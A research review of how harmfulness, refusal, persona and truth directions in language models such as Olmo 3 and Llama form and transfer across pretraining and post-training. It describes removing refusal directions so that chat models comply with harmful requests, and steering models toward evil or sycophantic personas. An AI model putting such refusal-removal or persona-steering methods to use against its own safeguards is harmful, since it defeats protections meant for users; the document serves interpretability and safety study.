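On held-out BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts, AUROC was about 0.9 or higher at step 0 and stayed close to 1 for most of training. Pace and colleagues had expected it to rise. Word cues can help a probe even in an untrained model, as they did in OLMo 2. But the moral-word probe there did only slightly better than chance at step 0, probably because its sentence pairs matched in length, structure and topic. BeaverTails prompts differ from Alpaca prompts in all three.

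To remove the word cues, Pace and colleagues had a language model rewrite the test prompts with the same meaning but different vocabulary. They gave it the 1,000 training prompts as a list of wording to avoid. At early checkpoints, AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. It stayed near 1 for violence and privacy even at step 0, so the rewritten prompts must still have contained some cue unrelated to meaning.

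The rewording may have added new cues that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The instructions suggested clinical terms or obscure slang for harmful prompts and formal or technical terms for harmless ones. Only the harmful prompts had to match the length and punctuation of the training set. AUROC on the reworded prompts also rose and fell sharply at particular checkpoints, including steps 80,000 and 200,000, and Pace and colleagues could not explain why.

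They then used test sets from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which had found the same weakness in probes on finished models. Wang and colleagues took harmful prompts from four benchmarks, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They also had GPT-4o paraphrase these cleaned prompts, changing the sentence structure but keeping the content harmless.

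In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca was 99.5% accurate on new prompts from the same sources. On the cleaned AdvBench prompts, which are harmless, its accuracy was only 20.6% because it flagged about four in five as malicious. Accuracy returned to 96.0% on the paraphrased versions, so the probe had largely learned what an AdvBench request looks like. On the original data, simple classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well as probes, with most scores above 95%.

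Pace and colleagues applied their BeaverTails directions to the AdvBench and HarmBench sets at every checkpoint. The table's range for the cleaned prompts comes from an earlier draft of their report, *harmfulness directions in olmo*.

| Harmful prompts compared with | Differences a probe could use | AUROC at step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca prompts | words, structure, topic | about 0.9 or higher |
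| Alpaca prompts, both sides reworded | structure, topic, some vocabulary | 0.6 to 0.8 for some categories, near the ceiling for violence and privacy |
| their own cleaned versions | the harmful words or phrases | about 0.5 to 0.7 |
| their own cleaned versions, paraphrased | harmful words and sentence structure | elevated again |

With the cleaned prompts, AUROC started near chance and rose fairly steadily through training, as expected if the model were learning something. High scores reappeared early in training when the harmless prompts also differed from the harmful ones in sentence structure, so sentence structure alone can produce part of the false signal. Switching to unfamiliar data did not remove it. AUROC was still unexpectedly high at some early checkpoints when MaliciousInstruct, another harmful dataset, was paired with several harmless ones.

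The rising curve on cleaned prompts does not necessarily contradict the failure that Wang and colleagues found. They counted how many cleaned prompts fell on the harmless side of a fixed threshold, whereas the curve shows AUROC, which does not use a fixed threshold. A probe can put harmful and harmless prompts on the same side of its threshold and still score the harmful ones higher.

The cleaned prompts control for structure but not vocabulary, because the harmful version still contains "bomb". An untrained model cannot relate that word to the other weapons in BeaverTails, but a trained model can, because it represents words with similar uses by similar vectors. The rise could therefore come from the model learning which words are related, rather than whether a request as a whole is harmful. Wang and colleagues also tested harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python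 process, and their probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them. Running that set across the Olmo 3 checkpoints would show whether the directions ever separate such questions from harmful ones.

Models may still have a concept of harm despite these results. When Wang and colleagues asked three chat models to classify the prompts, their accuracy was between 96.5% and 100%. A probe trained on badly matched data learns whatever separates the two sets most easily, even if the model also represents the distinction the researcher wanted.

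### Random labels

As another check, Pace and colleagues shuffled the harmful and harmless labels of the training prompts, computed a general harm direction from the shuffled groups, and tested it on correctly labelled prompts. Over 20 repetitions, AUROC averaged 0.512, close to chance, but the spread between repetitions grew substantially at later checkpoints. Some repetitions scored very high or very low.

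A short calculation shows why. Random shuffling rarely divides the harmful prompts exactly evenly. If the share of harmful prompts in one group exceeds the share in the other by δ, the difference between the group averages is

r = δ(μ_harmful − μ_harmless) + noise

where each μ is the average activation of a true class. With 1,000 prompts per class, δ is typically about 0.022 in either direction. The resulting direction contains a small amount of the true one, with a random sign.

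This small amount matters more when the classes are farther apart. In the round-cloud example with 4,096 dimensions, a typical shuffled AUROC is about 0.51 or 0.49 when the centres are 2 standard deviations apart, about 0.71 or 0.29 when they are 10 apart, and nearly 1 or nearly 0 when they are 40 apart. Real activations do not form round clouds, but the calculation reproduces the observed pattern, in which shuffled AUROCs average near 0.5 and spread more widely as the classes separate.

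A single run with shuffled labels is therefore a poor control late in training, because it can score 0.9 by chance. The average over many runs can reveal errors such as test prompts leaking into the training set. Testing whether the probe relies on cues from wording requires matched prompts, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to sentence structure as well as their link to harm.

For comparison, Pace and colleagues also computed a truth direction from a dataset of statements about cities. Its AUROC started well below the maximum and rose during pretraining, without the dips seen in several of the harmfulness curves. So the method does not automatically produce high scores at step 0. Pace and colleagues think the datasets explain this contrast better than any difference between truth and harm, and the cleaned-prompt results support this explanation.

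### Three blocks of similar directions

AUROC cannot show whether a direction has changed, so Pace and colleagues computed the cosine between the general harm directions at every pair of checkpoints, giving a 39-by-39 matrix. Neighbouring checkpoints had similar directions. Similarity fell with distance in training, gradually within three blocks and much more steeply between them. The first block covers early and middle pretraining, the second runs from late pretraining to the base model, and the third contains the SFT, DPO and Instruct models. The matrices for the seven separate categories looked almost the same.

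Uneven spacing between checkpoints can create false blocks in the matrix, because two checkpoints 100,000 steps apart will usually differ more than two 1,000 steps apart. Pace and colleagues reply that the block boundaries within the base model's training fall inside groups of evenly spaced checkpoints, not where the spacing changes. That is a good reason to take those boundaries seriously. The matrix still cannot show how the direction changed in the last third of pretraining, because it has no data from that period.

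The largest single shift came between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. Pace and colleagues were cautious about this shift because they did not know how many training steps separate the two. There were two rounds of SFT between them, the first on reasoning examples. *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints*, which describes an outside reproduction of the second round, gives 42,856 steps for the first round and 3,252 for the second. The total of about 46,000 is less than half the number of steps between neighbouring checkpoints late in the pretraining series, which had similar directions, so the number of steps alone does not explain the shift.

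The training stages used different data, so the cause of the shift is unclear. Safety data is one possible cause. By Ettinger and colleagues' counts, about 110,000 of the 2.15 million prompts in the Instruct SFT data (5%) came from three safety datasets. The share was 10% in the DPO data, yet the direction changed little during DPO. This is only weak evidence against safety data as the main cause, because DPO used far fewer prompts overall. Training harmfulness probes on each intermediate checkpoint of both SFT rounds would at least show whether the shift began with the reasoning examples.

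### Categories that stay distinct

The seven category directions remained distinct. Drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight cluster throughout training, hate speech and discrimination were further away, and privacy was the clearest outlier. Some of this arrangement was already visible at step 0, so shared vocabulary or sentence structure must account for part of it. The directions rearranged most between steps 0 and 100,000. Each category's similarity to the general harm direction settled within the first few thousand steps and stayed nearly flat until SFT, when privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to it.

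High cosines between these categories would be weak evidence of a shared concept of harm, because every direction subtracts an average of Alpaca prompts. Suppose the seven harmful averages and the harmless one all lay at distance 1 from a common centre, in mutually perpendicular directions. For two harmful averages a₁ and a₂ and the harmless average s,

(a₁ − s)·(a₂ − s) = s·s = 1

Each difference has length √2, so the cosine is ½ even though the two categories have nothing in common. The cosine between one category and the pooled direction would be √(4/7), or about 0.76. These are the proper baselines, rather than the 0.016 expected for two random directions.

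The shared average makes the directions more similar, so the finding that the categories remain distinct is more credible. Distinct categories can still have much in common. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) probed for 55 narrower kinds of harm and found that their directions occupied a subspace with few effective dimensions, one of them dominant. Steering along the dominant direction nearly eliminated harmful behaviour with little loss of usefulness. Olmo 3's categories could likewise share one strong component and differ in weaker ones.

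### Shared drift

Pace and colleagues also measured how far each class's average activation moved from one checkpoint to the next. The averages for the seven harmful categories moved a great deal at the start, then little except for a few sudden jumps, which came at the same checkpoints for all seven. The average for the harmless Alpaca prompts followed nearly the same curve. So did the spread of activations around each average, which shrank by orders of magnitude during training.

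If the model had been learning about harm in particular, one would expect the harmful averages to move while the harmless one stayed closer to its place. Different categories might also have moved at different times, as the model learned about fraud before drugs, for example. A simpler explanation is that training changed the whole activation space. Suppose an update transforms every activation in the same way, x → Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b a fixed shift. Then a category's direction changes as

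r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless → Ar

The shift b cancels and the same matrix A acts on all seven directions, so they turn together. A direction separating French from English would turn with them. A large change in a harmfulness direction is therefore not by itself evidence that the model's treatment of harm has changed.

The length of the directions fits this account. It changed sharply early in pretraining but only slightly between later stages, so most of the later movement was rotation. The early change resembles the one in OLMo 2, where a change in the scale of the activations accounted for the apparent loss of robustness.

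The matching curves make the evidence for a purely global change look stronger than it is. The averages of any two sets of English prompts have a large part in common, and if that part moves, both curves will rise and fall together even if the smaller part that distinguishes them changes differently. The category directions also share the Alpaca average, which makes their similarity matrices alike. These two effects could hide learning specific to harm. Pace and colleagues ask whether a single realignment map between checkpoints could account for most of the change. One could test this directly by fitting such a map on neutral text and measuring how much each harmfulness direction still moves after applying the map. The best candidate so far for a specific change is that privacy and hate speech moved towards general harm during SFT, while the other categories did not.

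### Directions that work at other checkpoints

Pace and colleagues also used the general harm direction as a frozen probe, computing it at one checkpoint and testing it at all the others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but were less accurate on post-trained models. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked on both later pretraining checkpoints and post-trained models. Probes from the post-trained models also worked on pretraining checkpoints from about the same step onwards, so something that the finished model uses to separate these prompts was in place after about 6% of pretraining.

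This is compatible with the large shift at SFT because, when the classes are far apart, as in the round-cloud example, the direction can move substantially while the old one remains good enough to rank the prompts.

The test used the original BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts, so part of what transferred may have been sensitivity to wording. A high AUROC at later checkpoints can also be misleading. The direction from the untrained model at step 0 did poorly at early checkpoints but reached a high AUROC at later ones. Once the classes are far apart, a direction can separate them even if it aligns only slightly, and by accident, with the line joining them, as the results with shuffled labels showed. Repeating the frozen-probe test on the cleaned prompts would show whether the change around step 80,000 concerns harmful content or the style of the two datasets.

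### Steering the finished model

Steering can test a direction without relying on how well it separates two datasets. Pace and colleagues took directions from six checkpoints across training and added them to the Instruct model's activations at one layer, with strengths from −2 to 2. In a second version, they scaled each direction relative to the size of the model's activations. Half the test questions were harmful and half were harmless, and a language model classified each answer as a refusal, compliance or incoherent text. Without steering, the Instruct model refused about 31% of the questions.

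Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made the output incoherent. Rescaling them did not give reliable control over refusal, so their length was not the only problem. With directions from about step 100,000 onward, small strengths changed the refusal rate predictably and caused little incoherence. Directions from post-trained checkpoints had a much stronger effect, and even modest positive strengths greatly increased refusal.

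The improvement may occur because later checkpoints represent harm better, or because their activation spaces are closer to that of the Instruct model that receives the vector. A direction from step 1,000 might represent harm well in its own model but not in the finished one, because the space has since rotated. Passing each direction through a realignment map before steering would help distinguish these explanations. In Amber, a truth direction from halfway through pretraining steered the chat model as well as the chat model's own direction did. Refusal may differ from truth because assistants learn it mostly in post-training, so a direction computed afterwards can include refusal features that a pretraining direction lacks.

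Adding the harmfulness direction raised refusal far more than subtracting it lowered refusal. From a baseline of 31%, adding it sometimes made the model refuse nearly everything, while subtracting it reduced refusal only modestly. This is partly because the rate could rise by 69 points but fall by only 31. Pace and colleagues also suggest that perceived harm is one of several inputs to refusal, so the others remain when it is removed. This fits *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, in which steering along a harmfulness direction made models interpret harmless instructions as harmful.

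The subtraction method may also have weakened the effect. Arditi and colleagues made models comply by removing a refusal direction at every layer. Pace and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount of a harmfulness direction at a single layer, so later layers could still recover the information from earlier tokens. Removing the harmfulness direction at every layer of Olmo 3 would show whether refusal has other inputs or the intervention was too weak.

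## Persona directions from pretraining to the finished assistant

The harmfulness directions in Olmo 3 came from prompts that people had collected, which each checkpoint only had to process, whereas a persona vector comes from text that the model itself generates while playing a character, such as a cruel one or a flatterer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted such vectors throughout the training of Olmo 3 7B. The paper concluded that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume", but its scores support a weaker claim, because for three of the four traits, vectors from early pretraining had almost no effect on the finished model.

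### From a description to a vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 for chat models. The method needs little more than a plain-language description of a trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The researcher asks a model the same questions under two contrasting instructions, such as to be evil and to be harmless. A second language model, the judge, scores the answers, and the researcher discards those that don't show the intended character. The persona vector v is again a difference of mean activations, this time between the two groups of remaining answers. The activations come from the answer tokens rather than the end of the prompt. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the method to 53 traits. Researchers also use persona vectors to watch for harmful changes during fine-tuning.

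Base models don't reliably follow instructions about how to behave, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues rewrote the instructions as stories. One describes a man, Alex, who takes satisfaction in other people's pain, and its counterpart describes an Alex who protects their wellbeing. The model then continues a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations gave 100 continuations for each version of the character. GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The vector was computed only from continuations that scored above 50 on both.

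For steering, they rescaled the vector:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

The vector v/‖v‖ has length one, and μ is the average length of an activation at that layer in the model being steered. With c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. Activations change greatly in size during pretraining, so without this rescaling, a vector of fixed length would be large relative to the activations at some checkpoints and small at others. The same change in size caused the apparent loss of robustness in OLMo 2.

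The four traits were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Most tests on base checkpoints used c = 0.5 at layer 16, but those for humour used c = 0.3 at layer 20. The reported effect is the average trait score with steering minus the average without it, over 20 neutral situations with ten continuations each.

### When extraction first works

The study used 17 checkpoints, from 4.2 billion tokens to the finished base model at 6.1 trillion. The continuations were incoherent at 4.2 billion tokens. Some were coherent at 8.4 billion, but none of the four traits yielded a vector. Extraction first worked at 12.6 billion tokens (step 3,000), which Moskvoretskii and colleagues report as 0.22% of pretraining. Steering that checkpoint with its own vectors raised the score for evil by 9.7 points, sycophancy by 12.1 and impoliteness by 16.9. By step 5,000, steering produced a continuation in which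 a character named Alex kills business competitors.

Humour appeared later than the other three traits. It first gave a vector at step 5,000, failed again at step 9,000, and never raised a base checkpoint's score by more than 9 points. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that each trait has its own onset and ceiling, but humour's later appearance is the only evidence for separate onsets. The other three traits appeared at the same checkpoint, and Olmo 3's released checkpoints, about 1,000 steps apart, are too widely spaced to show which came first.

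The ceilings are also hard to determine. After its onset, the effect for evil moved between 8.7 and 20.4 points with no clear trend, and the effect for sycophancy went from 7.2 to 42.5 and back to 22.1 at three successive checkpoints. Much of this variation is probably noise. A separate experiment on the finished base model found an evil effect of 11.2 points instead of 16.5. The standard deviation between answers was 26.5, which implies a standard error of about 2 points if all 200 answers are independent, and about 6 if the ten answers to each situation are nearly alike.

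Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether steering with any vector of the same size would have the same effect. At five checkpoints, they steered with random directions and with vectors computed after randomly swapping the labels of the two groups of answers, using three random seeds for each control. Both controls stayed near zero or lowered the score, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times larger, so the real vectors do carry information about the trait.

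The date of onset depends on the method. This one can't extract a vector from a checkpoint until the checkpoint can write coherent text in character, so step 3,000 is an upper bound on when the representation appeared. (The paper calls it a lower bound, also meaning that the representation may be older.) In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) avoided this requirement for Gemma 2 27B by having the chat version write the answers and the base version only read them. The same could be done with Olmo 3's first checkpoints, but it would need a control with an untrained model, since the harmfulness probes detected differences in wording even at step 0.

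The earliest available checkpoint of Apertus 8B comes at 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of pretraining. Directions for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness were all extractable by then, so the model's checkpoints can't be used to narrow down when they first became extractable.

### How far the vectors move

The first extractable vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those of the finished base model, though this is far above chance. The similarity then rose steadily, with most of the change coming early. A side experiment provides a better baseline than chance. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil from the finished base model in three ways, using descriptions of Alex, dialogues, and short stories. These vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, yet each could steer the model on the other two kinds of prompt. Two reasonable measurements of one trait at a single checkpoint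 can therefore differ nearly as much as the first and last vectors from pretraining.

As pretraining went on, sadism became more common in the evil continuations that the checkpoints wrote, and indirect answers that avoid a problem became rarer in the sycophantic ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues see this as the persona being refined. But each vector averages over the text that its own checkpoint wrote, so it would move when the text changed even if the model represented any given sentence exactly as before. Computing every checkpoint's vector from the same continuations would separate changes in the text from changes in the model's representations.

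### Pretraining vectors in the finished model

The next test was whether a vector from pretraining still steers the model after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The table gives the effect on Olmo 3 7B Instruct, in points out of 100.

| Source of the vector | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens | +0.1 | +4.7 | +0.8 | no vector |
| 415 billion tokens | +2.1 | +7.2 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
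| 3.0 trillion tokens | +4.8 | +11.1 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| Finished base model | +11.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 | +1.2 |
| Instruct itself | +19.4 | +20.1 | +20.6 | +8.6 |

The claim that very early vectors steer the finished model holds for sycophancy. For evil, the first vector raised the score by only 0.09 points on average, or 18 points in total across 200 answers. This is statistically significant because the test compares each prompt with and without steering, and a tiny rise can be very consistent when the unsteered score is close to zero. Impoliteness vectors from before 3 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining, had no significant effect. The random and shuffled controls only covered checkpoints steered with their own vectors, so effects of a point or two on the finished model still need the same controls.

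The vectors from the finished base model are better evidence. They moved all four traits, with an eighth to three fifths of the effect of Instruct's own vectors. (The comparison is loose for impoliteness because the two tests used different layers and strengths.) Some of what pretraining builds can therefore still be used for steering after post-training.

In Apertus, the finished base model's vectors raised sycophancy by 29.8 points and impoliteness by 28.7 in the chat version. Impoliteness vectors became reliably effective only from about 2.9 trillion tokens into the 15 trillion tokens of pretraining. Evil vectors barely transferred, with the final one raising evil by 32.0 points in the base model but only 4.5 in the chat model. No earlier vector raised evil by more than 9.2 points in the chat model, even though the earliest ones were applied at twice the strength of the last.

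### The rise at SFT and the fall at DPO

When each Olmo 3 model was steered with its own evil vector, the effect doubled at SFT and fell back at DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the effect rose because the vector became easier to extract. A chat model plays a role on request more reliably than a base model, so its answers may give a cleaner vector even if the model is no more inclined to evil.

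Their transfer results allow a test of this, because they also steered every post-trained model with the same base vector. The base vector corresponds to a frozen probe, so its results don't depend on how well extraction works in the later model, as they would with a vector extracted again from each model (a refit probe).

| Trait | Vector | Base | SFT | DPO | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
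| Evil | own | 16.5 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| | base | 16.5 | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Sycophantic | own | 16.2 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| | base | 16.2 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Humorous | own | 5.3 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |
| | base | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Impolite | own | 38.1 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| | base | 38.1 | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |

With the base vector, the rise at SFT disappears for sycophancy and nearly disappears for humour, as the extraction explanation predicts. For evil, about half of the rise remains, possibly because SFT made the model easier to push towards evil. But the test also changed at this point. The base model continues stories about Alex, whereas the later models answer in their chat format, and c rose from 0.50 to 0.55.

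The result for impoliteness depended heavily on how it was measured. Steering the SFT model with its own vector barely made it rude, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute to the polite register of its training examples. Steering the same model with the base model's vector, at a later layer and a higher strength, raised rudeness by 20 points. SFT had therefore not removed the capacity for rudeness, and the low score reflects the vector or layer more than the model's capacity.

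The step from SFT to DPO is a cleaner comparison, because the format and steering strength stay the same. With the base vector, the steering effect roughly halved for evil, humour and impoliteness and fell by a fifth for sycophancy. This supports the finding that DPO weakens these traits, but not the proposed explanation that the preference data penalised harmful content, since humour fell as much as evil did. DPO may instead make the model harder to steer away from its usual manner in any direction. Steering the SFT and DPO models towards a harmless trait, such as formality, would help test this.

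Another weakness of subtracting the unsteered baseline is that the score then depends on the model's default behavior. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that traits in line with a model's training, such as dependability, were already near their ceiling without steering, so they had little room to rise. It also reports that self-interest, which conflicts with safety training, was hard to increase even with strong steering. If post-training changed how sycophantic Olmo 3 is by default, the measured steering effect would change too, even if the direction worked as before.

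### Whether the model uses the direction

Moskvoretskii and colleagues infer from the transfer results that post-training inherits the persona directions of pretraining. This inference holds only if the model also uses the steering direction when nobody is steering it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention shows that changing the activations changes behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that the direction is the mechanism behind the behaviour.

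Some steering vectors change a model's behavior only when they are much longer than the differences that occur naturally in its activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen and a Llama model with vectors averaged from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. The vectors restored the task on prompts with scrambled examples, but they were 77 times as long as the natural difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural length, the vectors had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the result shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does.

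The same paper trained a model to write down a running state as it followed a series of moves, then changed the model's internal representation of one written state. The model did use this edit, applying the next move to the altered state in 80% to 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

Persona vectors have no such rule to check against, but two simpler tests are available. The first is to steer with v at its original length, which is the distance between the evil and harmless averages. Dividing v by its length discards that distance, so it is unclear whether steering by half an activation's length is close to it or many times greater. The second is to ablate the vector. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that steering can bypass the computation that would normally produce a feature, while ablation tests whether the behaviour needs that feature.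 If deleting an early pretraining vector from the finished model made it worse at playing a cruel character, the case for inheritance would be much stronger.

### Eliciting or installing a persona

The wider debate is about where an assistant's character comes from. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. The alternative is that post-training creates a new character with its own representations.

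The most direct support for the first view comes from Lu and colleagues, who worked in the opposite direction to Moskvoretskii and colleagues. They took the difference between a chat model's ordinary answers and its answers in other roles, and used this "Assistant Axis" to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When completing the phrase "My job is to", the steered models described supportive professions such as therapist and consultant more often, and mentioned religious purposes less. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters in pretraining, and that post-training later adds the association with being an AI.

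Probing results are less decisive. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds emotions equally decodable in base and instruction-tuned models and presents this as support for the persona selection model. But the result is also compatible with the view that post-training creates the Assistant, because a model could represent emotions before it has a character of its own.

Marks and colleagues raise the more general concern that representations reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to find reuse disproportionately often. The Olmo 3 study's design exposes it to this bias because it covered only traits that a base model can already act out. A trait that first appeared in post-training would have had no base vector to transfer.

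The claim that post-training only adjusts strength can be tested on behaviour. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models to answer as people who differed in one attribute, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how much this shifted the choice between two answers. If training only adjusts strength, multiplying every shift in the earlier model by the same number should predict the shifts in the later one. In Olmo 3, the best multiplier for the step from base to SFT reduced the prediction error by 3% compared with assuming no change. For the step from SFT to DPO, it reduced the error by 73%. SFT strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

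The test covered ordinary human attributes rather than harmful traits, and it measured answers rather than activations. Still, the result agrees with the fixed-vector scores, where DPO reduced three traits by about the same proportion while SFT raised evil and lowered sycophancy. "Volume" is therefore a fair description of what DPO does in Olmo 3, but not of what SFT does.

Laubrock takes a third position, that post-training mainly changes how a model turns what it represents into an answer. In one experiment, adding 2,000 labelled examples of human-written and machine-written news to otherwise identical fine-tuning data changed the model's judgments of authorship, while probe results on the texts themselves changed little. If the same holds for personas, pretraining supplies a direction for cruelty and post-training determines when it affects the assistant's answers. A vector from the base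 model would then still steer the finished model even if post-training had created the rule for using it, so successful transfer does not show whether post-training elicited the assistant's character or installed it.

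## Truth and refusal directions before and after post-training

Persona vectors from Olmo 3's base model kept part of their effect after post-training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran similar transfer tests on truth and refusal directions. A base model's truth direction worked in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own, while its refusal direction mostly failed. They concluded that post-training preserves the representation of truth and changes that of refusal. Part of the difference may come from the method, because a base model can answer true-or-false questions but seldom refuses anything.

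### Truth directions carry over

The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each in a base and an Instruct version. Du and colleagues added SFT versions of both, trained on Tulu, an open collection of post-training examples. They tested the models on six sets of short statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They computed mean-difference directions between true and false statements at the last token, using layer 12 in Llama. Heat maps show high cosine similarities between the directions from the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama.

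They then used the base direction as a frozen probe, computing it from five sets and testing it on the sixth. They also steered with it. The model had to label a statement TRUE or FALSE, and the score for a false statement was

effect = (P̃ − P) / (1 − P)

where P is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, and P̃ is the same quantity after steering. An effect of 1 means the largest possible shift. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the results were:

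| Statements about | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base probe | Effect, own vector | Effect, base vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

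The SFT version of Llama and the Instruct version of Mistral showed the same pattern. The base vector steered slightly better, but Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, so this may be because the base vector is longer rather than because its direction is better.

Du and colleagues dropped Mistral's SFT version from the probe test because it performed no better than guessing. But the same model handled most true-or-false statements well in another of their experiments, so it had evidently not lost the information. A probe failure on a model that still had the information would count against the general conclusion, so the case deserved a closer look.

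Du and colleagues' other experiment tested where a model stores facts. They ran a true and a false statement through a model, copied single activations from one run into the other, and recorded which copies changed the answer. The positions where copying changed the answer were nearly the same before and after post-training. Copying activations from the base model into the post-trained one almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Apparently, post-trained models can still use the base model's format for facts, and post-training adds formats that the base model can't use.

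### Refusal directions mostly do not

To find a refusal direction, Du and colleagues used 128 harmful requests from AdvBench and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, and chose the direction with Arditi and colleagues' method. They also tested small Qwen and Gemma models. Removing the direction should make a model refuse fewer harmful requests if the model depends on it, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The table gives the share of 100 answers that began with a stock refusal phrase.

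| Model | Test | No change | Own direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | removed, harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| | added, harmless requests | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu SFT | removed, harmful requests | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| | added, harmless requests | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | removed, harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
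| | added, harmless requests | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | removed, harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| | added, harmless requests | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The results for Llama Instruct and Gemma support the claim that refusal directions from the base model don't transfer to post-trained models. The Qwen results don't support it, at least for removal, because removing the base direction cut refusal from 0.85 to 0.13, nearly as much as removing the model's own direction. Du and colleagues still count Qwen as a failure of transfer, which is hard to accept given so large a drop. The SFT version of Llama is a poor test of removal because removing even its own direction hardly lowered refusal.

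Removing the base direction from base Llama also had little effect, lowering refusal only from 0.21 to 0.17, though adding it raised refusal of harmless requests to 0.59. Since removing it barely reduced the base model's own refusals, removing it from the Instruct model was unlikely to stop refusals there.

The base Llama direction may have failed partly because of the token position it came from. The selection procedure picked a token at or near the end of the user's instruction for base Llama, and the last token of the prompt for Llama Instruct. These positions can carry different information, so the very low cosine similarity between the two directions may partly reflect the change of position. Position can't be the whole explanation, because both of Gemma's directions came from the last token and the base one still failed.

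Du and colleagues suggest that DPO made Llama Instruct less prone to refuse than the Tulu SFT model, because the base vector affected the SFT model much more. Their comparison can't show this, since Meta's Instruct model does not descend from the Tulu model and the two differ in data as well as training stages. Adding the Tulu model's refusal direction to Llama Instruct raised its refusal of harmless requests to 0.98, and removing that direction cut its refusal of harmful requests to 0.36. Two separate rounds of post-training on the same base model therefore produced related refusal directions. Either the training examples were similar or the base model constrains which refusal directions can develop.

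### Readable in the base model, powerless in the chat model

A year earlier, Arditi and colleagues had reported evidence for the opposite view in an appendix. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through four chat models and the corresponding base models, and measured how closely the last token's activation aligned with the chat model's refusal direction. The activations aligned more closely for harmful instructions than for harmless ones, even in the base models. They took this as a sign that safety training reuses an existing direction.

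The appendix reports only activation measurements, with no steering experiments, so it doesn't conflict with the later result. The chat model's direction can be readable in the base model even if the base model's own direction doesn't control the chat model, as a small example shows.

Suppose that in a base model the centres of the harmful and harmless prompts lie 10 standard deviations apart along an axis h, and that activations don't vary along a second axis g. Post-training doesn't change h, but it trains the model to set g to 49 on harmful prompts and to refuse whenever g exceeds 25. In the chat model, the harmless centre is at (0, 0) and the harmful centre is at (10, 49). The chat model's refusal direction, scaled to length one, is (0.2, 0.98), and its cosine with the base model's direction, (1, 0), is only 0.2.

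When the chat direction scores the base model's prompts, the two centres are 10 × 0.2 = 2 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. The direction is readable in a model that has never refused anything. Control depends on g alone:

| Change made in the chat model | Value of g afterwards | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Base direction removed, harmful prompt | 49 | refuses |
| Base difference (10, 0) added, harmless prompt | 0 | answers |
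| Chat direction removed, harmful prompt | 0 | answers |
| Chat difference (10, 49) added, harmless prompt | 49 | refuses |

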